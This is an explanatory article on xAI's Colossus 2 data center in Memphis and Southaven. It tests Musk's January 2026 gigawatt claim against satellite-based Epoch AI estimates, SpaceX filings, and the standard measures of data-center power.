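# Colossus 2: xAI's gigawatt-scale AI training cluster in Memphis

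## What Musk announced in January 2026, and what Colossus 2 is

Colossus 2 is a group of data centers on the border between Memphis, Tennessee, and Southaven, Mississippi. Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI, began building it in early 2025 to train its chatbot, Grok. On 17 January 2026, Musk wrote on X, his social network, that Colossus 2 was "now operational." He called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and said it would be upgraded to 1.5 gigawatts in April.

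In January 2026, Musk claimed that Colossus 2 was running, that nobody else had built a training cluster so large, and that it would be 50% larger within about three months.

Much of the early coverage passed all this on as fact. Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s xAI brings 1GW Colossus 2 AI training cluster online* added that the cluster already exceeded San Francisco's peak electricity demand. The Ukrainian news site Komersant (2026) made the same comparison, but for the 1.5 gigawatts due in April. In Taiwan, where much of the world's server industry is based, *Elon Musk's AI Spur Drives Taiwan Supply Chain* (Chen, 2026) described the launch as another win for xAI and named the server makers that analysts expected to profit. But Tom's Hardware disputed the gigawatt figure almost from the start, citing satellite images to report that the site had cooling for only 350 megawatts.

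Musk's companies have stood by the claim. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and then prepared to sell shares to the public. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US law requires before such a sale, describes the company as the first to deploy "a coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster".

### Why training takes a cluster

An AI model like Grok is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training means setting them. A program feeds the model a stretch of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the program measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The program repeats this with more and more text. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers. The graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip first developed to draw images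 on screens, suits the work because it does thousands of these calculations at once.

A single GPU is far too small to train the models SpaceX is planning, and memory is the first limit. SpaceX expects these models to have several trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, even a one-trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes. Nvidia's H100, which xAI bought for its first cluster, holds 80 gigabytes, so storing that model would take 25 of them. Training needs several times more memory for intermediate results.

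Time is the worse problem. The research group Epoch AI tracks large data centers through satellite images and company documents, and the figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) imply that an H100 performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. Suppose a training run needs 10²⁶ operations, to take a round number. A single H100 would need

10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁵) = 5 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or roughly 1,600 years. A hundred thousand of them, if they never waited for one another, would finish in about six days.

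In practice they do wait. Engineers split each copy of the model across a group of GPUs, and each group works through different text. After each step the groups pool their corrections, because every copy must begin the next step with identical parameters. One slow link can hold up thousands of chips. A training cluster therefore includes the network that lets its GPUs work as one machine, and this tight coupling is what SpaceX means by "coherent".

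The first Colossus gives an idea of how such a machine fits together. Supermicro's *Success Story xAI Colossus Cluster* (2024), a case study by one of the suppliers, describes servers with eight H100 GPUs each, stacked eight to a rack and grouped eight racks at a time. Each group has 512 GPUs, so the 100,000 GPUs with which Colossus opened would fill about 195 groups.

Unlike training, running a finished model, which the industry calls inference, does not change the model's parameters. Each user's question needs comparatively few chips, and those chips don't have to exchange data with the chips answering other questions, so a company can spread inference over many buildings or rent machines elsewhere. xAI used outside cloud providers for inference in 2025, according to posts by Musk that LatestLY (2025) reproduced. He wrote that the first Colossus was training Grok and that the chips about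 to start up at Colossus 2 were also for training.

SpaceX's glossary defines an "AI training cluster" as a system for both training and running advanced models, so the company can use Colossus 2 for inference and still call it a training cluster.

### What a gigawatt is

Electrical power is a useful measure of an AI cluster's size. Chip counts become outdated quickly because each generation of GPU does far more work than the one before, and in recent years power has often been harder to obtain than chips.

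Watts measure how fast something uses energy. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. One gigawatt can supply about 750,000 American homes, according to The Edge Singapore. By that estimate, Musk's April upgrade would add as much demand as another 375,000 homes.

Musk did not specify in his post what his gigawatt figure covered. Such a figure can refer to the chips alone or to everything on the site, and it can describe equipment that is already running or equipment that the site could one day support.

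### The sites in Memphis and Southaven

xAI's first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, occupies a factory on Paul R. Lowry Road that the appliance maker Electrolux closed in 2020. The company chose it largely because the building was already standing. Fortune (2024) reported that the cluster came online over the Labor Day weekend, at the start of September 2024, with 100,000 H100s; BigDATAwire (2025) puts the first activation in July. By July 2025 Musk was counting 230,000 GPUs there, 30,000 of them Nvidia's newer GB200.

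Colossus 2 began with a warehouse of nearly a million square feet in Whitehaven, a neighborhood at the southern end of Memphis. The Decoder, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, dates xAI's purchase to 7 March 2025. An xAI affiliate paid almost $80 million for the property. Epoch AI's record of the site starts on 28 February, with land clearing beside the warehouse.

The warehouse stands just north of the Mississippi state line. On the other side, in Southaven, xAI took over a mothballed power plant that had belonged to the utility Duke Energy and filled the site with gas turbines. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) explains that the company burns the gas in Mississippi and sends the electricity into Tennessee because the grid could not deliver enough power on xAI's schedule. *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (Focal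 News, 1 December 2026) reported that the complex had since connected to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that generates most of the region's electricity.

xAI then expanded its computing across the line as well. On 30 December 2025, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI buys third building to expand AI compute power* (2025) reported, Musk announced the purchase of a third building without disclosing where it was. He named it MACROHARDRR, a longer version of Macrohard, xAI's joke at Microsoft's expense. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025) supplied the location from a report in The Information: the building was in Southaven and adjoined Colossus 2.

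Mississippi's governor confirmed the project nine days later. According to the Mississippi Governor's Office's *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026), xAI was refitting the building and expected to start operations there in February. Once complete, it would bring the company's computing power to nearly 2 gigawatts. Musk, quoted in the release, gives the same figure for "our Colossus training compute", which appears to include Colossus 1. The 1 and 1.5 gigawatts he claimed the following week were for Colossus 2 alone.

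Sources number the buildings differently. Musk's "third building" comes after Colossus 1 and the Whitehaven warehouse, while Epoch AI numbers only the buildings at Colossus 2. Epoch's Building 3 still had only half a roof in June 2026, so it is probably not MACROHARDRR, which xAI bought ready-built.

The name Colossus 2 has come to cover more as the site has grown. In its June filing, SpaceX used it for the company's data centers in both Memphis and Southaven. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026), a Russian trade report from early November, relays Musk's announcement of two more Southaven sites, named Spam and Gun Range, due by the end of the year.

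### Who owns it

Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and it absorbed X two years later. xAI was still a separate private company when he announced Colossus 2. Sixteen days later, on 2 February 2026, SpaceX bought it in a share exchange that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion.

In June SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time. It offered 555,555,555 shares at an expected price of $135 each, and Gaffney reports that it raised $75 billion. The filing put Musk's share of the votes after the sale at about 82 percent, so he has kept control of Colossus 2 even though its formal owner has changed. Until the sale, most public numbers about the site had come from Musk's posts and from people studying satellite images. The registration statement added chip counts and power figures from the company itself, which is accountable to regulators and investors for what the document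 says.

The new parent has renamed xAI twice. It became SpaceXAI in July 2026. In October, after President Donald Trump told federal agencies to refer to AI as "super intelligence", a user on X asked Musk whether the company could become SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence, and he agreed. The company was still called xAI when it built and announced Colossus 2.

xAI is no longer the only user of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's August 2026 entry also lists Cursor, a coding-software company that SpaceX acquired that month, and Anthropic, a rival AI developer. Anthropic can use all of Colossus 1 too, under a May 2026 agreement recorded in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026).

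### Timeline, 2024 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | The Greater Memphis Chamber announces that xAI will build Colossus in the city |
| July to September 2024 | Colossus 1 starts up with 100,000 GPUs |
| 7 March 2025 | xAI buys the Whitehaven warehouse for Colossus 2 |
| 22 July 2025 | Musk writes that the first Colossus 2 chips will start going online in a few weeks |
| October 2025 | The first group of chips at Colossus 2 is online, by Epoch AI's estimate |
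| 30 December 2025 | Musk announces the purchase of MACROHARDRR |
| 17 January 2026 | Musk announces that Colossus 2 is operational |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX acquires xAI |
| April 2026 | The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sues over the Southaven turbines |
| May 2026 | Anthropic agrees to use all of Colossus 1 |
| June 2026 | SpaceX sells shares to the public |
| July 2026 | xAI becomes SpaceXAI |
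| October 2026 | SpaceXAI becomes SpaceXSI |
| Early November 2026 | ServerNews reports plans for two more Southaven sites |
| 1 December 2026 | Focal News reports that Colossus 2 is drawing power from the Tennessee Valley Authority |

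## How the power of an AI data center is measured

Musk's gigawatt figure could have referred to any of several quantities. A company can quote the electricity needed by the chips, their servers or the whole site. It can also quote the output of its power plant, the supply that a utility has promised, or the size it hopes to reach.

### From the chip to the whole site

GPU server power is the total power used by the GPUs and the ordinary processors, memory and networking parts in their servers. IT power also includes the storage, the switches that link the servers and the machines that manage the cluster. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and the electricity lost as heat in the site's electrical equipment.

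Epoch AI has estimated how much each layer adds, mostly from Nvidia's specifications for GB200 systems, the hardware in the first part of Colossus 2. At full load, the servers need 1.53 times as much power as their GPUs. All the IT equipment needs 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the facility needs 1.4 times as much as the IT equipment. Multiplied together, these ratios mean the facility needs 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs, so about 41% of the electricity goes to the GPUs.

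The ratio of facility power to IT power is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

facility power = IT power × PUE

Operators usually calculate PUE from average consumption over a long period. But a site also needs enough power for the hottest afternoon of the year, when cooling uses the most, so Epoch AI uses a "peak PUE," the ratio between the two maximum capacities. Its *Methodology* defaults to 1.2 for hyperscalers (giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. The 1.4 falls between the average of 1.44 that the Uptime Institute, which surveys data centers, reports for sites of at least 30 megawatts and the 1.35 that SemiAnalysis uses for a typical rented facility with Nvidia chips. Some operators do far better, such as Google, which averaged 1.09 in 2025.

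The first cluster at Colossus 2 makes a good worked example. SpaceX's registration statement gives it about 110,000 GB200 processors and about 210 megawatts of "compute power," which comes to

210 MW ÷ 110,000 = 1.9 kilowatts per GPU.

Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean GPU server power and multiplies it by 1.14 to get 239 megawatts of IT power. Because xAI is not a hyperscaler, the default peak PUE (the ratio of facility power to IT power) is 1.4, which brings facility power to about 335 megawatts.

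The table gives that cluster's size on each measure. The last column shows how much power a whole site would need if its owner claimed one gigawatt on that measure.

| Measure | First cluster at Colossus 2 | Facility power behind a claim of 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs alone | about 137 MW | 2.4 GW |
| GPU server power | 210 MW | 1.6 GW |
| IT power | 239 MW | 1.4 GW |
| Facility power | about 335 MW | 1 GW |

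### Power plants, grid contracts and plans

Installed generating capacity is the most power that a site's own turbines could produce together. A company that depends on them needs spare capacity because turbines break down and need servicing. In *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, Measured AI counts about 1 gigawatt of IT equipment in xAI's three buildings and a 1.2-gigawatt gas plant that supplies two of them. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the complex would need 1.4 gigawatts in total, so the plant's capacity matches neither the IT power nor the facility power.

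Contracted grid supply is the most power a utility has agreed to deliver, and announced figures can be much higher. On 29 November 2026, Musk wrote that a new high-voltage connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) would bring Colossus 2 almost a gigawatt more. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), TVA had not given an amount or a date, and its last documented approval was for more than 100 megawatts.

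Figures for planned capacity are even looser. Epoch AI's August 2026 entry projects 1,531 megawatts of IT power at Colossus 2 by late February 2027. In early December Musk wrote that the site's IT capacity would double in about 30 days. TMTPost's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*, a Chinese news item, puts the doubled capacity at roughly 2.5 gigawatts. The target dates are less than two months apart, but the forecasts differ by almost a gigawatt.

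Companies use different definitions of "operational," the word Musk used in January. In a comparison of how long sites took to build, Epoch AI noted that some companies consider a site operational when it starts drawing power for its operations, and others when its first computing cluster comes online.

### How Epoch AI estimates IT power

Most independent figures for Colossus 2 start from satellite images, because outsiders don't have access to the site's electricity meter. Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from company announcements or the news. It then buys existing satellite images or commissions new ones, and looks for features that warehouses and factories rarely have together: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free, low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and put on a roof, but counting fans requires much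 sharper ones, with each pixel covering 30 centimeters or less.

The fans are useful because nearly all the electricity that a computer consumes turns into heat, and the site has to remove it. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. From the type of a cooling unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up, the model predicts how much heat the unit can remove. Then

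IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The division accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, which the cooling system also removes. Cooling capacity therefore lies between IT power and facility power. The 350-megawatt figure that Tom's Hardware reported for Colossus 2 was a cooling capacity.

The model worked well for one of Google's buildings in Omaha. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans at 5.5 meters across, and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion. But the analyst has to identify the type of cooling correctly. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic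 for a building that size. Colossus 2 also uses air-cooled condensers, as well as air-cooled chillers.

Permits provide details that photographs can't. A data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel backup generators, and the permit documents list the number and capacity of the generators. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak power demand, although it increasingly falls short at the largest AI sites. Permit applications for gas turbines can include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. However, permits describe what companies intend to build, and those plans can change. Epoch AI also uses company statements, including Musk's posts, and sometimes video and thermal images from drones, which help show whether a building is running.

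When a company discloses how many chips it has installed, Epoch AI can skip the fans:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14.

Epoch AI considers this method more reliable, and at Colossus 2 it could compare the two. An image from September 2025 showed 121 chillers, enough for 200 megawatts according to the cooling model. The chip count that SpaceX published in 2026 implies 239 megawatts for the cluster that started up in October 2025. For June 2026, Epoch AI had estimates of IT power of about 850 megawatts based on the cooling equipment, about 900 based on the turbines, and 946 based on SpaceX's chip and power figures. It adopted the 946-megawatt estimate.

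Without a disclosure, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from the data center's power. It infers the type of chip from what the company has recently bought, allowing three months for installation, and divides the estimated IT power by the power each chip needs. For xAI this could be circular, because Epoch AI's record of the company's chips comes from its own study of the company's data centers. Epoch AI says it avoids this by using only the independent parts of its chip records.

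Epoch AI estimates that its figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 946 megawatts, the range is about 680 to 1,320, which is too wide to show whether a site has reached a gigawatt. The cooling model alone could be off by a factor of two in either direction, depending on how hard the operator runs the equipment. But in the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect, and elsewhere they fell between 77% and 118% of a reference value such as a chip-based estimate. Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data, so the comparison probably overstates its accuracy. Power at Colossus 2 can be estimated more reliably than at most sites because SpaceX has disclosed chip counts.

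### H100-equivalents

Because newer chips do more computing for each watt, Epoch AI also converts every site's chips into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵).

The divisor is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 on 8-bit numbers, the format Epoch AI believes most leading developers use in training. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that speed with "sparsity," a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Epoch AI halves the figure because, as far as it knows, most large training runs don't use the shortcut.

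By this formula, the first 110,000 GB200s at Colossus 2 equal about 278,000 H100s, or about 2.5 each. This counts each GB200 as one GPU. Strictly, a GB200 is a module with two GPUs, so 110,000 of them would hold 220,000 GPUs and equal about 556,000 H100s. But in Epoch AI's experience, people in the industry who quote a number of GB200s usually mean single GPUs, and it reads SpaceX's count that way.

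The choice between megawatts and H100-equivalents can change a ranking. In the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 second in the world by IT power, behind Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, but first by H100-equivalents. Neither number measures how well a company uses its chips. H100-equivalents are based on theoretical peak performance, so a cluster whose GPUs spend half their time waiting for data has as many as an identical cluster whose GPUs stay busy.

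### Why the estimates change

The figure for a data center can change because the owner installed more equipment or because someone revised the estimate of what was already there. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, an automatic log, therefore lists "buildout progress" separately from "revisions". Epoch AI's *Changelog* explains two corrections from April 2026. Epoch AI moved the date for 600 megawatts at the site in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle operates for OpenAI from 1 April to late May, because a post by Oracle implied that only 200 megawatts were running. It also cut the projected capacity of Meta's Prometheus site from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents, after an industry expert said the estimate included buildings that weren't part of the AI cluster.

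Epoch AI has also changed the main measure in its database from facility power to IT power. Facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power, so a site with exactly one gigawatt of facility power would appear in the current rankings at roughly 770 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which launched the database, forecast that Colossus 2 would pass a gigawatt of facility power in February 2026. Anyone comparing that forecast with a recent ranking has to convert between the two measures first.

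Epoch AI's latest change to its estimate of Colossus 2's power capacity was an increase of 32%. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed the site at 946 megawatts on 6 November 2026, and a month later TMTPost quoted 1,246 megawatts, the figure in Epoch AI's updated overview. The overview gives no reason for the increase. The most likely explanation is that half of the planned equipment came online early, because the extra 300 megawatts are about half of the growth that Epoch AI had projected for the site by February 2027, and its estimate in H100-equivalents also rose by about half of the projected amount. The increase is still smaller than the error that Epoch AI allows for.

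### SpaceX's own measure, and what the site really uses

SpaceX reports its own measure, "Nameplate Compute Draw," which is the number of GPUs installed at the end of a period multiplied by their "all-in power draw." It excludes cooling, distribution losses, lighting and security systems, so it is well below facility power. The definition is unclear on whether "all-in" includes the network and storage between the servers, so the measure could fall anywhere from GPU server power to IT power.

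SpaceX's figure for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 combined was 1.0 gigawatt on 31 March 2026. Epoch AI's estimates from that spring are lower, at 490 megawatts of IT power for Colossus 2 and 340 for Colossus 1 (the latter from its list of past capacities), or 830 together. Some of the gap may be because SpaceX counts every GPU it has installed, while Epoch AI looks for signs that a cluster is running.

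The metric is a capacity, and SpaceX states that it does not represent actual consumption, despite the word "draw." Epoch AI's figures are also capacities, although its overview describes Colossus 2 as "drawing" 1,246 megawatts. A chip's rated power is a maximum, as Epoch AI notes in its work on chip sales, and its actual use depends on its workload. Epoch AI puts average consumption across the data centers it tracks at 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. At that rate, the first cluster at Colossus 2, which has 335 megawatts of facility power, would use 200 to 270 megawatts on average.

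Better numbers may come from an annual survey that the US Energy Information Administration proposed on 27 November 2026. It would cover data centers of one megawatt or more and replace estimates of their electricity use with data from each facility. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) puts the number of respondents at 1,400. The agency is taking comments until 26 January 2027.

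## What was running at Colossus 2 when it was announced

When Musk made his announcement on 17 January 2026, Colossus 2 had one large cluster running, with about 110,000 GPUs and roughly a quarter of a gigawatt of computing equipment. Part of a second cluster may have been running too. The satellite images and SpaceX's own chip counts both rule out a full gigawatt at the site.

### How the site grew

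In its registration statement, SpaceX lists a first cluster at Colossus 2 of about 110,000 GB200s with 210 megawatts of compute power, and a second of 110,000 GB300s, a newer Nvidia chip, with 220 megawatts. The next expansion was to add at least 220,000 more GB300s and over 400 megawatts. On 3 June 2026, SpaceX still described that expansion as yet to come. With it, Colossus 2 would have at least 440,000 GPUs and 830 megawatts.

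SpaceX gives no calendar dates alongside these figures, so Epoch AI matched the blocks to satellite images. By 22 August 2025, SemiAnalysis had counted 119 air-cooled chillers at the site, with roughly 200 megawatts of cooling capacity, and judged in *xAI's Colossus 2* that this was enough for about 110,000 GB200s. Nine months later, SpaceX published the same number of chips for the first cluster. In early September, the gas turbines in Southaven were in place but not fully connected. In an image from 19 October, they looked connected and the battery facility looked finished, so Epoch AI dates the first cluster from that image.

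The best image for testing Musk's claim dates from 13 January 2026, four days before he made it. Since October, xAI had added chillers, batteries and turbines. It had nearly finished one array of air-cooled condensers, which use large fans to release heat outdoors, and had started two more. Epoch AI kept its estimate for that date at 239 megawatts. The first array was working by 6 April, and Epoch AI counts the second cluster from then.

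The table gives Epoch AI's record. The facility power column multiplies IT power by Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4.

| Date | Clusters counted | IT power | Facility power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | First | 239 MW | about 335 MW | 278,000 |
| 13 January 2026 | First | 239 MW | about 335 MW | 278,000 |
| 6 April 2026 | First and second | 490 MW | about 686 MW | 556,000 |
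| 15 June 2026 | First, second and the next expansion | 946 MW | about 1,324 MW | 1,112,000 |
| 25 February 2027 (projected) | All of these, plus Building 3 | 1,531 MW | about 2,143 MW | 1,824,000 |

These are mostly the dates of photographs, so a cluster may have started up weeks before the row in which it first appears.

The June estimate relies partly on the size SpaceX had given for its next planned expansion. Epoch AI concluded from new cooling equipment and turbines that this expansion had happened on schedule. SpaceX's later results support that conclusion. Fortune's *SpaceX revenue surges 92% to $7.8 billion, blowing past Wall Street expectations* (2026) reports that the company's total computing capacity had reached 1.4 gigawatts, up from 0.4 a year earlier. SpaceX had reported 1.0 gigawatt at the end of March, so the second-quarter increase was about the size of the planned expansion.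 If anything, the 946-megawatt estimate is low, because SpaceX promised "at least" 220,000 GPUs and "over" 400 megawatts.

By early December, Epoch AI had raised its estimate to 1,246 megawatts. Its August projection of 1,531 megawatts assumed that xAI would complete Building 3, finish the cooling arrays already under construction and add three more. The site would then have about 1,390 megawatts of permanent cooling, and Epoch AI expected mobile coolers to supply the rest.

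### The finding of 350 megawatts of cooling

Two days after Musk's announcement, Epoch AI replied to him on X that Colossus 2 was running but probably would not reach a gigawatt until May. It also said the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell GPUs (the Nvidia chip family that includes the GB200 and GB300) at full power, "even in winter conditions." The same fans can remove more heat when the outside air is cold.

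The Tom's Hardware article *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* put the site's cooling capacity at 350 megawatts. A copy of the article at 3DTested (2026) reproduces both Musk's announcement and Epoch AI's reply. The article dates the announcement to 19 January, but that was the date of the reply.

Musk may have based his gigawatt figure on the planned 550,000 GPUs. SpaceX's figures for the first two clusters work out to 1.9 and 2.0 kilowatts per GPU, so their servers alone would need 1.05 to 1.1 gigawatts. Cooling of 350 megawatts could support at most about 350 megawatts of IT power, enough for roughly 160,000 GPUs.

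That is still more than the 110,000 in the first cluster, so part of the second could have been running in January. SpaceX says the second cluster took 64 days. If the company started counting when the first came online, and that was around 19 October, the second was ready by about 22 December.

The second cluster may also have started early, judging by SpaceX's totals. In the original May version of its registration statement, SpaceX reported a nameplate compute draw of 0.8 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates Colossus 1's IT power at 340 megawatts, and adding the first cluster at Colossus 2 brings the total to 579 megawatts. The difference of about 220 megawatts matches the size of the second cluster.

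But the later totals fit a different schedule equally well, in which xAI installed the second cluster between January and March 2026 and the next expansion between April and June. SpaceX's figure rose by 0.2 gigawatts in the first of those quarters and 0.4 in the second. The totals are rounded too coarsely to show which schedule is right. In either case, 350 megawatts of cooling could not have supported two complete clusters at full load, because they would have needed 490 megawatts of IT power.

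### Could the estimates be wrong enough?

Epoch AI's usual margin of error is a factor of 1.4. At the top of that range, Colossus 2 would have had 335 megawatts of IT power in January, or about 470 megawatts of facility power. For Musk to have been right, Epoch AI's estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 4.2 if he meant IT power, or 3 if he meant facility power.

The cooling estimate has a wider margin of error, up to a factor of two according to Epoch AI. If Colossus 2 had twice the reported cooling, and all 700 megawatts of it went to computing equipment, the site's facility power would be 980 megawatts, still slightly short of a gigawatt even with every assumption in Musk's favor.

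SpaceX's figures are better evidence because they do not depend on counting fans. The first two clusters together have 430 megawatts of compute power. Even if both were fully running on 17 January, that converts to 490 megawatts of IT power and 686 megawatts of facility power. For 490 megawatts of IT power to require a gigawatt of facility power, the site would need a PUE above 2, far worse than the 1.44 average that the Uptime Institute reports for large data centers.

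Subtracting Epoch AI's 340 megawatts for Colossus 1 from SpaceX's nameplate total of 0.8 gigawatts gives a similar answer, about 460 megawatts for Colossus 2 at the end of 2025. The January claim is inconsistent with SpaceX's accounts and with Epoch AI's estimate, even allowing for its margin of error.

### SpaceX's case for a gigawatt

SpaceX's claim in its registration statement differs from the one Musk posted. The company says xAI was the first to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster" and credits it with the "largest coherent supercomputer." The gigawatt covers both sites. SpaceX says Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 "collectively provide approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power" and have additional power capacity for running the data centers.

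The case is stronger than the cooling figure alone suggests. SpaceX's figure of 0.8 gigawatts at the end of 2025 is nameplate compute draw, which excludes cooling and electrical losses. At a PUE of 1.4, it implies at least 1.1 gigawatts of facility power. If SpaceX's count is right, the company probably did have more than a gigawatt of AI data centers when Musk wrote his post, counting everything installed at both sites.

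Musk wrote that "the Colossus 2 supercomputer" was operational and called it a gigawatt cluster. He was not announcing Colossus 1, which had been running since 2024. Nameplate compute draw also includes GPUs that xAI had installed but were not yet in use, so it is poor evidence of what was operational.

Two sites form one "coherent" training cluster only if their GPUs can work together on the same model. SpaceX's glossary calls the data centers of Colossus 2 "part of" its coherent gigawatt-scale cluster, which suggests that it counts Colossus 1 as the other part. But by the time SpaceX filed that wording in June, its rival Anthropic had already agreed to rent all of Colossus 1.

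The definition of "gigawatt-scale" is generous too. SpaceX applies the term to anything designed to produce, carry or use roughly a gigawatt of power or more. A data center could qualify because of its design, before its owner had installed any chips, or because it had a large power plant. Colossus 2 had such a plant by mid-May 2026, when Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, estimated that the 59 turbines visible in satellite images could generate about 1.3 gigawatts. Musk's January post left out these qualifications, saying "now operational" and "Gigawatt" rather than "gigawatt-scale."

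### When Colossus passed a gigawatt

The date depends on which sites and equipment are included. The table's first four rows use Epoch AI's estimates and apply a PUE of 1.4 to both sites. The last two use SpaceX's nameplate figures.

| What counts toward the gigawatt | Capacity around the January announcement | When it passed 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, IT power | 239 MW | Between mid-June and early December 2026 |
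| Colossus 2, facility power | about 335 MW | Between 6 April and 15 June 2026 |
| Both sites, IT power | 579 MW | Between 6 April and 15 June 2026 |
| Both sites, facility power | about 810 MW | Between 13 January and 6 April 2026 |
| Both sites, nameplate compute draw | 0.8 GW | Around the end of March 2026 |
| Both sites, facility power implied by nameplate compute draw | at least 1.1 GW | By the end of 2025 |

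For Colossus 2 alone, facility power gives the earlier date for reaching a gigawatt. The site needed 714 megawatts of IT power to reach a gigawatt of facility power, and that figure is about halfway between Epoch AI's April and June estimates. If capacity had grown steadily, the site would have reached it around 10 May. Capacity grew in blocks, so the true date could be several weeks earlier or later.

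Epoch AI's January forecast of a May date was therefore fairly accurate, if it referred to facility power, the measure Epoch AI uses to compare how quickly sites reach a gigawatt. Its November 2025 forecast of February was too optimistic.

The date when IT power reached a gigawatt is much less certain. Epoch AI still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts on 6 November, but that estimate dated from June. The site was close enough to a gigawatt that it could have reached it at any time over the summer or autumn. Because 946 megawatts was a low estimate, it may already have done so in June.

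### The 1.5 gigawatts promised for April

On 6 April, Colossus 2 had 490 megawatts of IT power and about 686 megawatts of facility power, less than half of what Musk had promised for April by either measure. It was still short by both measures in mid-June.

By Epoch AI's estimates, the site's facility power passed 1.5 gigawatts sometime between mid-June and early December, which would make the upgrade between six weeks and seven months late. That facility power corresponds to 1,071 megawatts of IT power. The December estimate of 1,246 megawatts of IT power implies facility power of about 1.7 gigawatts. If Musk meant IT power, the site had still not reached 1.5 gigawatts in early December.

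Musk had promised the upgrade for Colossus 2, and the target looks closer only if Colossus 1 is counted too. SpaceX's nameplate figure of 1.0 gigawatt at the end of March implies at least 1.4 gigawatts of facility power across the two sites, so together they may have passed 1.5 gigawatts in April.

Musk has since set larger targets for the whole company. On SpaceX's second-quarter earnings call, he said computing capacity would exceed 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and be closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 by the end of 2027, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*.

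## Which data center reached a gigawatt first

Musk's January post also claimed that Colossus 2 was the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Public records show no other company with a gigawatt cluster on the day of the post, but they also show that Colossus 2 was far from the largest AI data center. New Carlisle, which Amazon built in Indiana for Anthropic, had 626 megawatts of IT power, while Colossus 2 had 239. Five other sites, including Colossus 1, had IT power between those two figures, according to Epoch AI's data.

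Over the next five months Colossus 2 grew faster than any of its main rivals, and by late November it was the largest by a clear margin. New Carlisle was probably the first to reach a gigawatt of facility power, and Colossus 2 was probably the first to reach a gigawatt of IT power.

### The rivals and their claims

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of IT power for mid-January and mid-June 2026. The B200 and B300 are the GPUs inside Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems.

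| Data center | Chip owner | User | Chips | Mid-January | Mid-June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | Amazon Trainium2 | 626 MW | 910 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | Nvidia B300 | 368 MW | 368 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | Nvidia B200 | 321 MW | 636 MW |
| Colossus 2 | xAI | xAI, Anthropic, Cursor | Nvidia B200, B300 | 239 MW | 946 MW |
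| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | Nvidia B200, B300 | 206 MW | 412 MW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | Nvidia B200 | Not yet running | 369 MW |

Amazon, like Musk, announced a site well before it was finished. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reported that New Carlisle became "fully operational" in October 2025. Amazon was then running seven of 30 planned buildings. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that those seven held nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips and expected more than a million by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists four more buildings as starting up by 23 December. If they held as many chips per building as the first seven, the total was then about 785,000 and passed a million the following March. Amazon eventually wants 2.2 gigawatts at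 the site.

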